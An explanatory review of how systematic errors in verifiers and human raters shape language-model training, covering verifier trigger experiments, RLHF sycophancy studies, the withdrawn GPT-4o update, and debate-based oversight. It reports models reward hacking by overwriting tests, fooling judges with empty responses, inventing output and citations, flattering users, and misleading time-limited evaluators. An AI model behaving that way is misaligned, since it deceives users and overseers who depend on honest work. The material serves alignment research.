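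Human errors in an answer key can do similar damage. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. A method designed to correct for noisy rewards did not reliably help. It assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct, which isn't true of mistakes in an answer key.

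### Errors tied to what the student writes

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran the most direct comparison of random and systematic errors in a verifier. They used addition and subtraction of decimal numbers, which a program can check perfectly, and added one fault at a time to the checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with new questions at every step and four sampled answers per question. The table gives each model's accuracy, in percent, on 500 further questions.

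| What the verifier gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
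| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the two students were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time. Random errors mostly lowered accuracy by a few points, though OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. A student that learns more slowly may still have been improving when a fixed-length run ended.

Systematic false negatives acted much like random errors. The student can still earn rewards for correct answers by changing how it writes. Egashira and colleagues tested this with a verifier that rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved normally. OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language-identification program misclassify its answers. However, if a verifier rejects every answer on some topic, rewording doesn't help, and the student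 will learn nothing about that topic.

Systematic false positives did far more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so all the advantages were zero and learning stopped. Accepting near misses on only one side of the true value led to a worse result than accepting them on both sides, especially for OLMo, even though the one-sided verifier made fewer errors. The one-sided rule probably taught the student to overestimate or underestimate.

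J, measured before training, would have poorly predicted which of these verifiers lowered accuracy most. The verifier that randomly accepts half of all wrong answers has a J of 0.5 and lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 3.4 points. The last verifier in the table would have a J close to 1 if measured on a student that seldom writes "python", yet training with it reduced accuracy to almost zero.

### Why some triggers are worse than others

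The words "Certainly" and "python" earned the same reward but led to different habits. The student rewarded for "Certainly" began its answers with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. The student rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code that it could not run and made up the output. Training reinforced the whole answer, including the made-up output.

To measure such differences, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. They take the answers that contain the trigger, calculate their advantages with an error-free verifier, and average them. The result is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the others, and negative if they tend to be worse. The team then repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers. Four examples show the pattern:

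| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | True accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |

Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the trigger was "reason step by", the student kept repeating its instructions and never gave an answer. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear as the student learned to solve the problems. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread even when they were rare, because they appeared alongside correct work. Accuracy then levelled off.

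Gupta and Joshi summarize this as a rule that the damage follows the trigger's conditional advantage times its initial frequency. Both factors matter, but the table shows that multiplying them is too simple. The product is −0.017 for "reason step by" and −0.008 for "let me verify", yet the first phrase destroyed the student's accuracy and the second did almost no harm. The two phrases with positive products left accuracy 17 to 21 points lower than "let me verify" did. It seems that the sign of the conditional advantage determines whether an exploited trigger causes a plateau or a collapse, and that frequency helps determine whether the student exploits a harmful trigger at all.

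How often the verifier makes its error also depends on the student. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Qwen model already trained to follow instructions. This model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty verifier did not harm it.

A trigger that works only some of the time is much less dangerous. When "python" earned the undeserved reward in half the cases, the student did not exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. At 80%, Qwen started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. Gupta and Joshi say the student did not exploit the trigger at 50% because the conditional advantage was too low. This can't be the reason, because the calculation of that advantage uses an error-free verifier and gives the same result however often the trigger works.

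A better explanation is the difference in reward between a correct answer and a wrong answer with the trigger. If the trigger always works, both earn 1. If it works half the time, the wrong answer earns 0.5 on average, so a student that can learn to solve the problems earns more by doing so. If it works 80% of the time, a correct answer earns only 0.2 more on average, which may be why the student first learned to give wrong answers with the trigger.

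The pattern held across three repetitions and in a model with 32 billion parameters. But Egashira and colleagues wrote all of these faults themselves, and a real verifier may have no fault that a student can trigger so easily.

### Whether real verifiers behave this way

Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. In one measurement that Gupta and Joshi cite, such a program rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.90. A language model in the same role rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. If these errors were random, both verifiers would only slow the student's learning.

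Test suites for code are a useful intermediate case because they often accept wrong programs. In a preregistered experiment, a student model learned to solve tasks from MBPP, a public collection of short programming problems. The reward came from the original tests in one arm, which let some wrong programs pass, and from a stricter set in the other. Both arms used the same tasks, random seeds and computing power.

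According to Gupta and Joshi, the lenient tests raised the reward during training by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out tasks differed by only 0.20 points, and a loss of more than 0.75 points is unlikely given the data. The share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow over 800 training steps, and the model had already written the same wrong programs before training. Only about half of the programs that passed the lenient tests but failed the strict ones were wrong, so the lenient tests were also somewhat more accurate than the strict tests suggested.

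Students trained against language-model judges have behaved much more like the student rewarded for "python". Some judges accept responses that contain no answer if they have a certain superficial form. In one case, a student came to give a response of this kind 94% of the time. In another, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses, which the student settled on within about 170 steps. Larger judges are not reliably harder to fool, and adding more judges may help little because they tend to make the same mistakes.

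Students can also learn to interfere with the program that tests them. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning reward without doing the intended task. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, students could overwrite the tests. Six students first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained such a hack. Two of the six were hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight students learned to hack.

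### Inherited and amplified errors

Li and colleagues describe these results as two competing accounts. In one, a student inherits its wrong answers from the model it started as, and reinforcement learning does not add to them. In the other, reinforcement learning amplifies them. The first account has a simple mathematical basis. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best possible student gives answer y to question x a probability proportional to

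π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the model before training. All accepted answers have the same r, so their probabilities grow by the same factor. Suppose the model starts with 40% correct answers, 10% wrong answers that the verifier accepts, and 50% that it rejects. If training removes the rejected answers, 80% of the rest are correct and 20% are wrong. One in five accepted answers was wrong before training, and one in five is wrong afterwards.

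Real training departs from this because the same weights produce the answers to every question. An answer that earns a reward on one question becomes more likely on others, and an answer that the verifier rejects becomes less likely on others. Let u be the share of questions on which the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer, and V the share of all the student's answers that it currently accepts. Leaving out the standard deviation, the wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the verifier accepts it and −V elsewhere. If the student is equally likely to give the answer on every question, and each question affects all the others equally, the average push is

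u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

When V is 40%, training amplifies a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on 70% of questions and suppresses one that it accepts on 10%. Once V reaches 80%, training suppresses both. The verifier's overall false-positive rate doesn't appear in the result.

Li and colleagues tested this on a very small language model, with about 100,000 parameters, that multiplied single digits. The verifier always accepted one wrong answer to each of the 64 problems, and the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, an average of 12.8% of the accepted answers to each problem were wrong. When every problem had a different wrong answer, training lowered this to 2.5% and true accuracy reached 97%. When all the problems had the same wrong answer, 16.0% of accepted answers were wrong after training and true accuracy reached 84%.

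With a fully shared wrong answer, the wrong share ranged from 2% to 56% across runs, so the average increase is not reliable. With larger training steps, however, the wrong share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 points. The effect of sharing disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model, as expected if the effect comes from shared weights.

The number of errors was again a poor predictor of the student's accuracy. Li and colleagues gave a verifier two sets of wrong answers, one shared by all the problems and one specific to each problem, then repaired one set or the other. Both repairs removed the same number of errors, but repairing the shared set left the student 8 points more accurate than repairing the problem-specific set, or 38 points more accurate with larger training steps.

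This could explain why lenient tests did so little harm. A wrong program that passes the tests for one task is usually useless for any other, so u is low. A response that fools a judge whatever the question has a u of 1, as does a hack that overwrites the tests. Each of Zhu and Kang's wrong keys applied to only one question, but the keys were the student's own mistakes, and reasoning that produces one may well produce others.

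Li and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis, and two results fit it poorly. Training with lenient tests left the share of wrong programs about the same, although a low u should have reduced it. Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted "let me verify" on every question, but the student did not exploit it. The formula leaves out how a trigger relates to correct work, which made a large difference in those experiments. It may also matter that Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers in their model before training, whereas a student facing a real judge may have to discover what the judge accepts. Nobody has measured u for the language models and verifiers in the studies that Li and colleagues are trying to reconcile.

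## Models trained on human ratings

No program can check whether advice is sound or an explanation is honest, so for such tasks developers train a reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the assistant to score highly on it. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that raters' mistakes make this method fatal for very capable models. The argument is item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of obstacles to building such models safely. It has three steps:

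1. Human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".
2. The best predictor of their ratings therefore predicts the errors too, so it describes how people judge and not what they really want.
3. A system that perfectly maximises those ratings will seek out the cases where people give high scores by mistake, and this kills them.

Yudkowsky doubts that people will solve the problems on the list in time, with no second chance if the first critical attempt fails. He does not claim that any of them is unsolvable in principle.

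A student model can lower its loss by learning its raters' systematic mistakes as well as the truth. Suppose raters answer 100,000 yes-or-no questions and get 1% wrong, with all the mistakes on one recognisable subject. A student that always favours the truth does best by giving the true answer a probability of 99%, which makes its total loss about 8,100 bits. A student that also predicts the mistakes has almost no loss, but it needs a rule for where they occur. A rule of one or two sentences takes far fewer bits than it saves, since 8,000 bits can hold about 1,000 characters of text. No short rule could predict random mistakes. Finding a rule for systematic mistakes lowers a neural network's loss, even though the network does not literally search for the shortest description of its data.

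### The objection from noisy labels

In Zack Davis's 2024 dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, an optimist called Simplicia finds it plausible in theory that flawed ratings could teach a model to game its training. But networks learned MNIST digits from twenty random labels for every correct one, so she asks why biased ratings would cause a disaster rather than a small drop in performance. Her pessimist opponent, Doomimir, doesn't answer the question, but readers discussed it in the comments.

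One commenter replied that the MNIST experiment, if anything, supports item 20. The correct label was always the most common or tied for most common, and accuracy fell to about half when it was tied. Item 20 is about questions that raters usually get wrong, and by the same reasoning, the student would learn the wrong answer to those. The commenter added that the experiment is not very relevant either way.

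Another participant objected that a rater who often mislabels a digit the same way is also making a regular, easily described error, even if most of the labels are right. If regularity were the problem, accuracy should have fallen steadily as these errors became more common, but it hardly fell until the wrong label was as common as the right one. The first commenter answered that top-1 prediction hides such errors as long as they are a minority of the labels.

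The objection does show that a regular error can be harmless, which item 20 doesn't mention. The reply adds that such an error does harm only if the wrong answer is the more common one on some recognisable kind of question. Assistants usually sample their responses, and neither side settled whether top-1 prediction is a good model of an assistant trained on ratings.

We can work this out for a standard reward model, which assumes that raters prefer response A to response B with probability

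P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is the reward. If 80% of raters prefer the correct answer, its reward is higher by log 4, or 1.39. The best possible student under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), up to a constant. The table shows how often such a student gives the wrong answer if it starts out equally likely to give either.

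| Raters who prefer the wrong answer | Wrong answers, β = 1 | Wrong answers, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.0001% |
| 40% | 40% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% |

With the stronger penalty, the student repeats the raters' mistakes as often as they make them. With the weaker penalty, it behaves much like a top-1 student even though it samples. It almost never makes a minority mistake and makes a majority mistake nearly every time. So training on ratings with a weak penalty also tolerates noise, but only when the mistakes are in the minority.

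Participants also disagreed about Burns and colleagues' experiments, in which larger student models copied fewer of their supervisor's errors. One participant cited this trend as evidence that item 20 does not describe an obvious cause of disaster. The pessimist replied that copying accounted for an estimated 28 of a student's 34 points of error, though this estimate is probably too high.

A third view was that developers can usually stop larger students from getting worse by ending training early. Performance would then level off, because developers would have to stop sooner as students got larger. It could still fall if greater size sped up learning the errors more than learning the task. The commenter was more worried about rewarding outcomes instead of having people judge each step, because performance might then keep rising while very bad behaviour occurred too rarely to be noticed.

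None of this shows that inherited errors lead to catastrophe. On a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, an ideal student has at most twice its raters' error rate. Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on the third step, in which the system seeks high ratings.

### Predicting ratings and maximising them

In a 2015 essay, *Two Kinds of Generalization*, Paul Christiano compared two systems for labelling videos. One predicts the label a person would give. The other connects videos with descriptions in roughly the way a person's brain does. The two could agree on every ordinary video but might disagree about one that shows only the text "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple". A person might accept the offer, so the first system might answer "apple".

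This flaw hardly matters if the system only labels ordinary videos, since they don't contain bribes. But a thorough search for the video most likely to get the label "apple" will find the bribe.

The same thing can happen with written answers. Suppose 70% of a student's answers are correct, 29% are plainly wrong, and 1% are wrong but so persuasive that raters prefer them to correct ones. If raters compare two answers at random, they prefer a wrong answer to a correct one only 1.4% of the time. Now let the student write several answers and give the one that raters like best:

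| Answers to choose from | Final answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.01% |

The raters' judgement is the same in every row. Light selection on their ratings removes plainly wrong answers, but heavy selection favors wrong answers that persuade them. These are similar to the false positives that a model can exploit in a verifier.

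Davis, still writing as Simplicia in the comments, points to a similar rise and fall in an experiment by Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who trained a language model to summarise text under KL penalties of different strengths. As the penalty weakened, the reward model's scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. The most heavily optimised summaries contained triple question marks and the phrase "pls halp". People disliked these, so the error was in the reward model, which had only 1.3 billion parameters, and optimisation exposed it.

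Simplicia finds the KL penalty somewhat reassuring because a language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and RLHF then changes its behaviour only a little. She expects some flattery, but thinks threatening or bribing raters would take the model too far from its starting point. A commenter writing as Doomimir replies that nobody has derived a safety guarantee from a small KL divergence. He adds that pretraining on human writing should make raters' habits easier to exploit.

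The size of the penalty partly supports Simplicia. If a model uses a tactic with probability p before training and always uses it afterwards, the KL divergence is at least log(1/p). This is 2.3 for flattery that appears in one response in ten, and 13.8 for a bribe that appears in one in a million. The bribe's penalty is only six times larger, although the bribe was 100,000 times rarer. A moderately larger reward would make up the difference, so the penalty alone does little to prevent bribery. The more practical obstacle is that reinforcement learning can't reward a bribe that the model never offers.

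The commenter also has a simpler explanation for the lack of bribes. Raters know the model can't pay or hurt them, so tricking them works better. He recalls a scouting exercise in which people had to talk a partner into opening a fist. Only two succeeded, one by handing over a dollar and the other by convincing the partner that the exercise had already ended.

Item 20 therefore seems right about a system that maximises ratings perfectly. How close real training comes to perfect maximisation depends on how long it runs, how strong the penalty is, and which responses the student happens to try. Davis similarly says that the argument concerns a limit, while actual training includes pretraining, penalties and early stopping.

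### The human simulator

A student can also learn to tell people what they already believe without searching for high ratings. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* with an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. To predict well, the AI has to keep track of what is happening in the vault. Its developers then use people's answers as labels to train a *reporter*, an additional part of the model that answers questions about the vault.

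Two different reporters would fit these labels. A *direct translator* reports what the AI knows. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

The two reporters have the same loss if people answer every training question correctly, but the human simulator has a lower loss if people make even a few predictable mistakes. Removing those mistakes from the training data therefore removes the simulator's advantage without giving the translator one. As with the deer and horses, more labels of the same kind can't distinguish the two reporters.

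Which reporter a network learns would then depend on which is easier for training to find. Christiano wrote in a 2015 essay that searching for short programs tends to produce a system that reasons about the person, while searching for small circuits tends to produce one that reasons as the person does. Davis thinks existing language models look more like the second kind, and he regards the question as empirical. The commenter writing as Doomimir disagrees, partly because people who work with RLHF have told him that larger models exploit raters' mistakes more, though he gives no measurements.

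In the closest experiment, Burns and colleagues put the supervisor's answer in the prompt. The result shows that a student will simulate its supervisor when doing so is trivially easy, but it does not show how easily a model could infer a rater's beliefs from the question alone.

Finding the truth inside a model without labels is not yet a dependable alternative. Canavan and colleagues found that most of their methods became less accurate when the prompt mentioned a professor's opinion. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that combining the scores of several probes in such tests helped occasionally but not reliably.

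### Flattery in ratings and in reward models

An assistant that flatters its users might have learned to do so from the raters, from a reward model that mispredicted the raters' preferences, or from optimisation that made a rare habit common. One way to tell these causes apart is to show people the responses. The error is in the reward model if people dislike a response that it scores highly, and it is human if they approve of a wrong response. Only the human error is inherited in item 20's sense, though optimisation can amplify either kind.

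In 2017, Amodei and colleagues reported an early example in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The robot learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera. Raters mistook this for a grasp because they couldn't see the difference from the camera's angle.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated why language-model assistants are sycophantic, meaning that they give answers that match a user's views instead of correct ones. All five assistants in the study, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, did this in four kinds of writing task. These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current assistants are sycophantic. They are more useful for tracing where the behavior came from.

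Sharma and colleagues first analysed about 15,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset of human preferences. They used a language model to describe features of each response, then fitted a regression to predict which response people had chosen. Agreement with the user's views was among the most predictive features. Raters also valued truthfulness, so agreement was one influence among several, but this is direct evidence that people systematically prefer responses that agree with the user, before any reward model or optimisation is involved.

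The team then wrote responses to common misconceptions. Some sycophantically agreed with the user, some briefly corrected the mistake, and others corrected it with a helpful explanation. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the sycophantic response above the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the helpful correction above the sycophantic response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic one higher 45% of the time. People also usually preferred the helpful correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

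These figures fit the distinction between minority and majority errors. If 45% of comparisons favour the sycophantic response, the correction is still preferred on average, and a student that could write both would learn to correct the user. But the sycophantic response is preferred to a brief correction almost every time, so training favours agreement more in a student that can't explain the mistake well than in one that can. The researchers chose the responses in these comparisons, however, and a student in training may find more persuasive ones.

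Optimising against the reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. The assistant was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so some of its sycophancy came from pretraining or from fine-tuning on example responses. The study shows that human preferences reward sycophancy, but not how much of an assistant's sycophancy they cause.

### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

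*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on evaluators using two tasks that are hard to check quickly. The model either answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers, or wrote programs to solve competition problems. Human evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer, and the researchers knew which answers were correct. The models had about 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants had even then.

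After RLHF, evaluators accepted more answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs. In the reading task, the model learned to select or invent supporting evidence. In the programming task, it wrote code that was harder to read and passed simple tests despite being wrong.

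Evaluators with limited time accepted answers that they would have rejected if they had known the truth. They made these mistakes more often after the model was trained, so the increase came from optimisation, which is a different process from copying a fixed set of bad labels. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are wrong and people accept 30% of those. Then 12% of all its answers are wrong but accepted. If training raises the acceptance rate for wrong answers to 50%, that share rises to 20%, although the model is no less accurate.

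The result may not fully apply to ordinary assistants, for two reasons. The rewards during training came from automatic stand-ins for human judgement, such as a learned reward model or a few simple tests, so errors in the stand-ins also contributed to the result. The time limit also made the evaluators easier to mislead than experts with several hours would be. However, commercial raters work under time limits too, and better models will produce work that takes longer to check.

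### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. Users soon reported that it praised poor ideas and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. This is probably the clearest case of sycophancy in a widely used product.

In its published explanations, OpenAI said that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. One of several changes was an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

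The users who rated responses apparently had a systematic preference for agreement, which would have done less damage if OpenAI had given their ratings less weight. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the new rating signal from the other changes, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Before release, the new model did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model. A trial that measures what users like shares the raters' bias, so it can't detect a model that has learned to exploit that bias. Held-out weak labels have the same defect when developers use them to decide when to stop training.

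### What people prefer when the answer concerns them

Later in 2025, Cheng, Lee and colleagues directly tested how people respond to flattery, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first compared personal advice from 11 language models with advice from people. The models endorsed the user's actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described manipulating or deceiving someone.

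About 1,600 people took part in two preregistered experiments, and some of them discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who received sycophantic responses became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these responses as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

No model in these experiments learned from the participants' ratings, so the preference for flattery came only from the participants. They preferred flattery on average, so collecting more ratings will not remove this error. The comparison between models and human advisers is weaker evidence about training. Assistants endorse users more often than people do, but the difference could come from human ratings, instructions to be supportive, or both.

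If ratings are supposed to measure how much a response pleases the user, a high rating for flattering the user by endorsing their side in a conflict is correct. The same rating is an error if it is supposed to measure whether the user would still value the advice after learning how the conflict turned out, but the student gets the same label in either case.

### Mistakes that leave no complaint

The studies of sycophancy could identify errors because the researchers knew the right answers or had human advice for comparison. Users noticed the GPT-4o update because its flattery was crude. The commenter who writes as Doomimir argues that the more typical failure is one that nobody notices, so developers never try to fix it. He gives several hypothetical examples:

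- Raters share a popular misconception that experts have corrected. The model may have read the experts, but it earns more reward for repeating the misconception.
- Experts share the misconception too, so hiring them as raters does not help.
- Detailed citations look convincing, and raters have no time to check them, so the model learns to invent them.
- One option works well at first and has terrible costs decades later, as leaded petrol did. Raters judge it long before the costs appear.

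Simplicia replies to such worries that developers can study these systems and correct their errors now, while the systems are still too weak to do serious harm. This works for invented citations, which anyone can look up. It is harder when raters, developers and experts all share a misconception, because the model's wrong answer looks correct to all of them.

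## What oversight schemes can do about systematic error

*Scalable oversight* methods give people help, often from AI, with judging work they could not judge alone. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the idea as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. For example, a rater might use an assistant that points out flaws, or watch a *debate* in which two models argue for opposite answers.

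### Matching the remedy to the error

Oversight schemes combine several ingredients, which remove different kinds of error.

| Ingredient | Errors it can remove | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| More labels, repeated ratings, votes | Random | Raters err independently, and the right answer is the most common one |
| Trusted labels on a chosen subset | Systematic, if the subset includes them | Someone can label the subset correctly |
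| Knowledge of where people err | Systematic, of a known kind | Researchers have found the important weaknesses |
| Questions that avoid the bad region | Systematic, even in unknown places | People can judge another route to the same answer |

Which answers an expert checks matters as much as how many. Suppose raters have judged 10,000 answers and are wrong about 200 of them. An expert who checks 500 at random will find about 10 mistakes. If the expert instead checks 500 flagged by a model trained to criticise answers, and these include 100 of the mistakes, the expert will find ten times as many. The model may have missed the other 100 because it makes the same mistakes as the raters. The random check is still worth doing, because it gives an unbiased estimate of the overall error rate.

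Developers can correct for a bias they know about. If tests show that raters give extra credit for agreeing with the user, developers can subtract that credit from responses that agree. *Can we trust the judge* proposes adding models of human bias, based on signal detection theory, to debate experiments. The theory separately measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones and how readily the judge accepts answers in general. Neither approach helps with a bias that nobody has noticed.

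### A budget for unknown errors

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI proposes a debate rule for handling human errors when nobody knows where they are. He treats the human judge as an *oracle* H, which takes a question and returns an answer that may differ if the question is repeated. A procedure M breaks a large question into a tree of smaller ones, puts the smallest to H and combines the answers into a result, M(H). Running M in full would take far too many human judgments, so the debate has to settle the question while skipping most of the tree.

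The theory of debate usually assumes that M(H) would be safe if someone ran it in full. When H errs at random, M can query H enough times for the errors to cancel. When H is systematically wrong about some questions, M has to reach its answer through other questions, which Irving thinks is a demanding requirement. He instead starts from a weaker procedure that would be safe if H made no mistakes, and adds the assumption that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from a distribution μ.

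In the debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute her. Bob may choose a set of questions and replace the human's answer to any of them with whatever he likes. If R(x) = 1 marks the questions in his set, the rule limits him to

P(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

When both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins only if her argument survives every choice Bob could make. Bob could choose to correct exactly the answers that H gets wrong, since we assume this is within his limit. An argument that survives therefore reaches the same conclusion as it would with a judge who made no mistakes. The people running the debate don't have to know where the mistakes are, but Bob has to find them.

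Suppose a claim is true if more than half of 1,000 small questions have the answer "yes". If μ gives every question the same weight and ε is 5%, people may be wrong on up to 50 questions, and Bob may overwrite 50 answers.

| Correct "yes" answers | "Yes" answers people give | After Bob's changes | Simple majority | With Bob's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 480 | 530 | 480 | Accepts a false claim | Rejects it |
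| 540 | 540 | 490 | Accepts a true claim | Rejects it |
| 620 | 570 | 520 | Accepts a true claim | Accepts it |

Alice needs at least 551 "yes" answers from people to win. At most 50 of these can be wrong, so a claim that wins must be true. But people may also have said "no" by mistake up to 50 times, so she is sure to win only if at least 601 of the correct answers are "yes". The 551 threshold keeps false claims from winning, but true claims with 501 to 600 correct "yes" answers may lose.

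Bob can't write his set down, because it has to cover every question the debate might reach. Irving suggests freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, once the main question is known. During the debate, Cliff is asked whether he rejects a given small question, and he is reset each time so that he can't adapt. Sampling questions from μ checks that he doesn't reject too many. At an ε of 1%, he should reject about 100 or fewer of 10,000 sampled questions. But Cliff may have to work out much of the debate in advance, and Irving is not sure how to avoid this.

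The guarantee is also less clear for debaters with limited computing power, who can reject only sets of questions they can describe efficiently. The errors they miss may also be hard for a student to imitate, but a single such error can still decide a debate. Irving presents the protocol as theory and reports no experiments.

### Which questions to count

The assumption about ε means little without specifying μ, the distribution of questions. μ could be the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive, or the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters put to them. Irving warns that the two could be very different, because debaters might steer towards strange questions that mostly fall within the small fraction people get wrong.

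Suppose people are wrong on 100,000 questions in a natural pool of 10 million, or 1%. A debate that asks 1,000 questions could draw them all from those 100,000. People's 99% accuracy on the pool would then be no evidence that they had answered any question in the debate correctly. If the rule measures Bob's limit on overwriting answers on the same pool, he can overwrite all 1,000, which prevents Alice from winning with a false claim. But he can also overwrite every answer in any other debate of that size, so she could hardly prove a true claim either.

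Measuring ε on the induced distribution limits Bob to 10 of the 1,000 answers. Developers can observe this distribution, whereas they may not know the natural one. But the assumption about ε becomes much stronger, since people have no track record on the odd questions that debaters invent, and further training can change those questions again. A reward model that does well on ordinary responses has the same problem when a student searches for high-scoring ones.

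### How large to make ε

Wei Dai, in a comment on Irving's post, asked how an experiment could establish ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on teams of experts with plenty of time, which helps them estimate ε if they know μ. As an alternative, he suggested raising ε until debates stop being useful for some task, such as safety research, and then lowering it a little, though he concedes that this isn't ideal.

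The first reply detects only the mistakes that experts correct. Suppose experts rightly disagree with ordinary raters on 3% of questions, and both groups are wrong on another 2%. Developers would set ε at 3% when the raters' true error rate is 5%. In the example with 1,000 questions, people might give 535 "yes" answers when the correct number is 485. Bob could overwrite 30, leaving 505, and Alice would win with a false claim. The second reply finds the largest ε that developers can use, which may be smaller than people's real error rate.

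A single error rate may also be too simple. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, notes that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. Some of these causes produce mostly random errors, but manipulation can produce very predictable ones. An ε measured with rested judges and honest debaters might not hold once the debaters had learned to manipulate the judges.

### True claims that rest on few answers

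Wei Dai's other objection uses the analogy of a debate about one computer program, with a judge who can tell whether any given program will ever stop running. If μ covers all programs, the questions relevant to this one are a tiny fraction of μ, so Bob can overwrite the answers to all of them. Alice could then win only by proving her claim without the judge. Irving's replies about ε do not address this case.

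Measuring ε on the induced distribution would remove part of the difficulty, because a debate's own questions would no longer be a tiny fraction of the total. Claims that depend on a few answers would remain hard to prove. An argument with 20 steps, all of which must be right, fails if Bob overwrites one. Alice would need several arguments for the same conclusion, and some true claims may have only one.

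In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) build a similar restriction into the rules. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. Bob can win by showing that a few mistakes among the sub-claims would overturn her conclusion. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim and the debate continues on that.

In one example, a claim counts as true if most of the correct papers in a field support it. If Alice relies on 50 papers out of 99, one mistake is enough to overturn the claim, and she loses. If she relies on two thirds of the papers and the claim is false, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she relies on. Bob therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of catching her by picking one of those at random. His chance of doing so in all three rounds is at least 1/64, so 300 repetitions would miss the lie less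 than 1% of the time. Checking the whole tree would mean checking 99³, or about 970,000, sub-claims.

Li, Xun and colleagues argue that people should distrust an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. This rule seems reasonable for a review of a scientific field, but it is more restrictive in computer security, where one flawed line can make a program unsafe.

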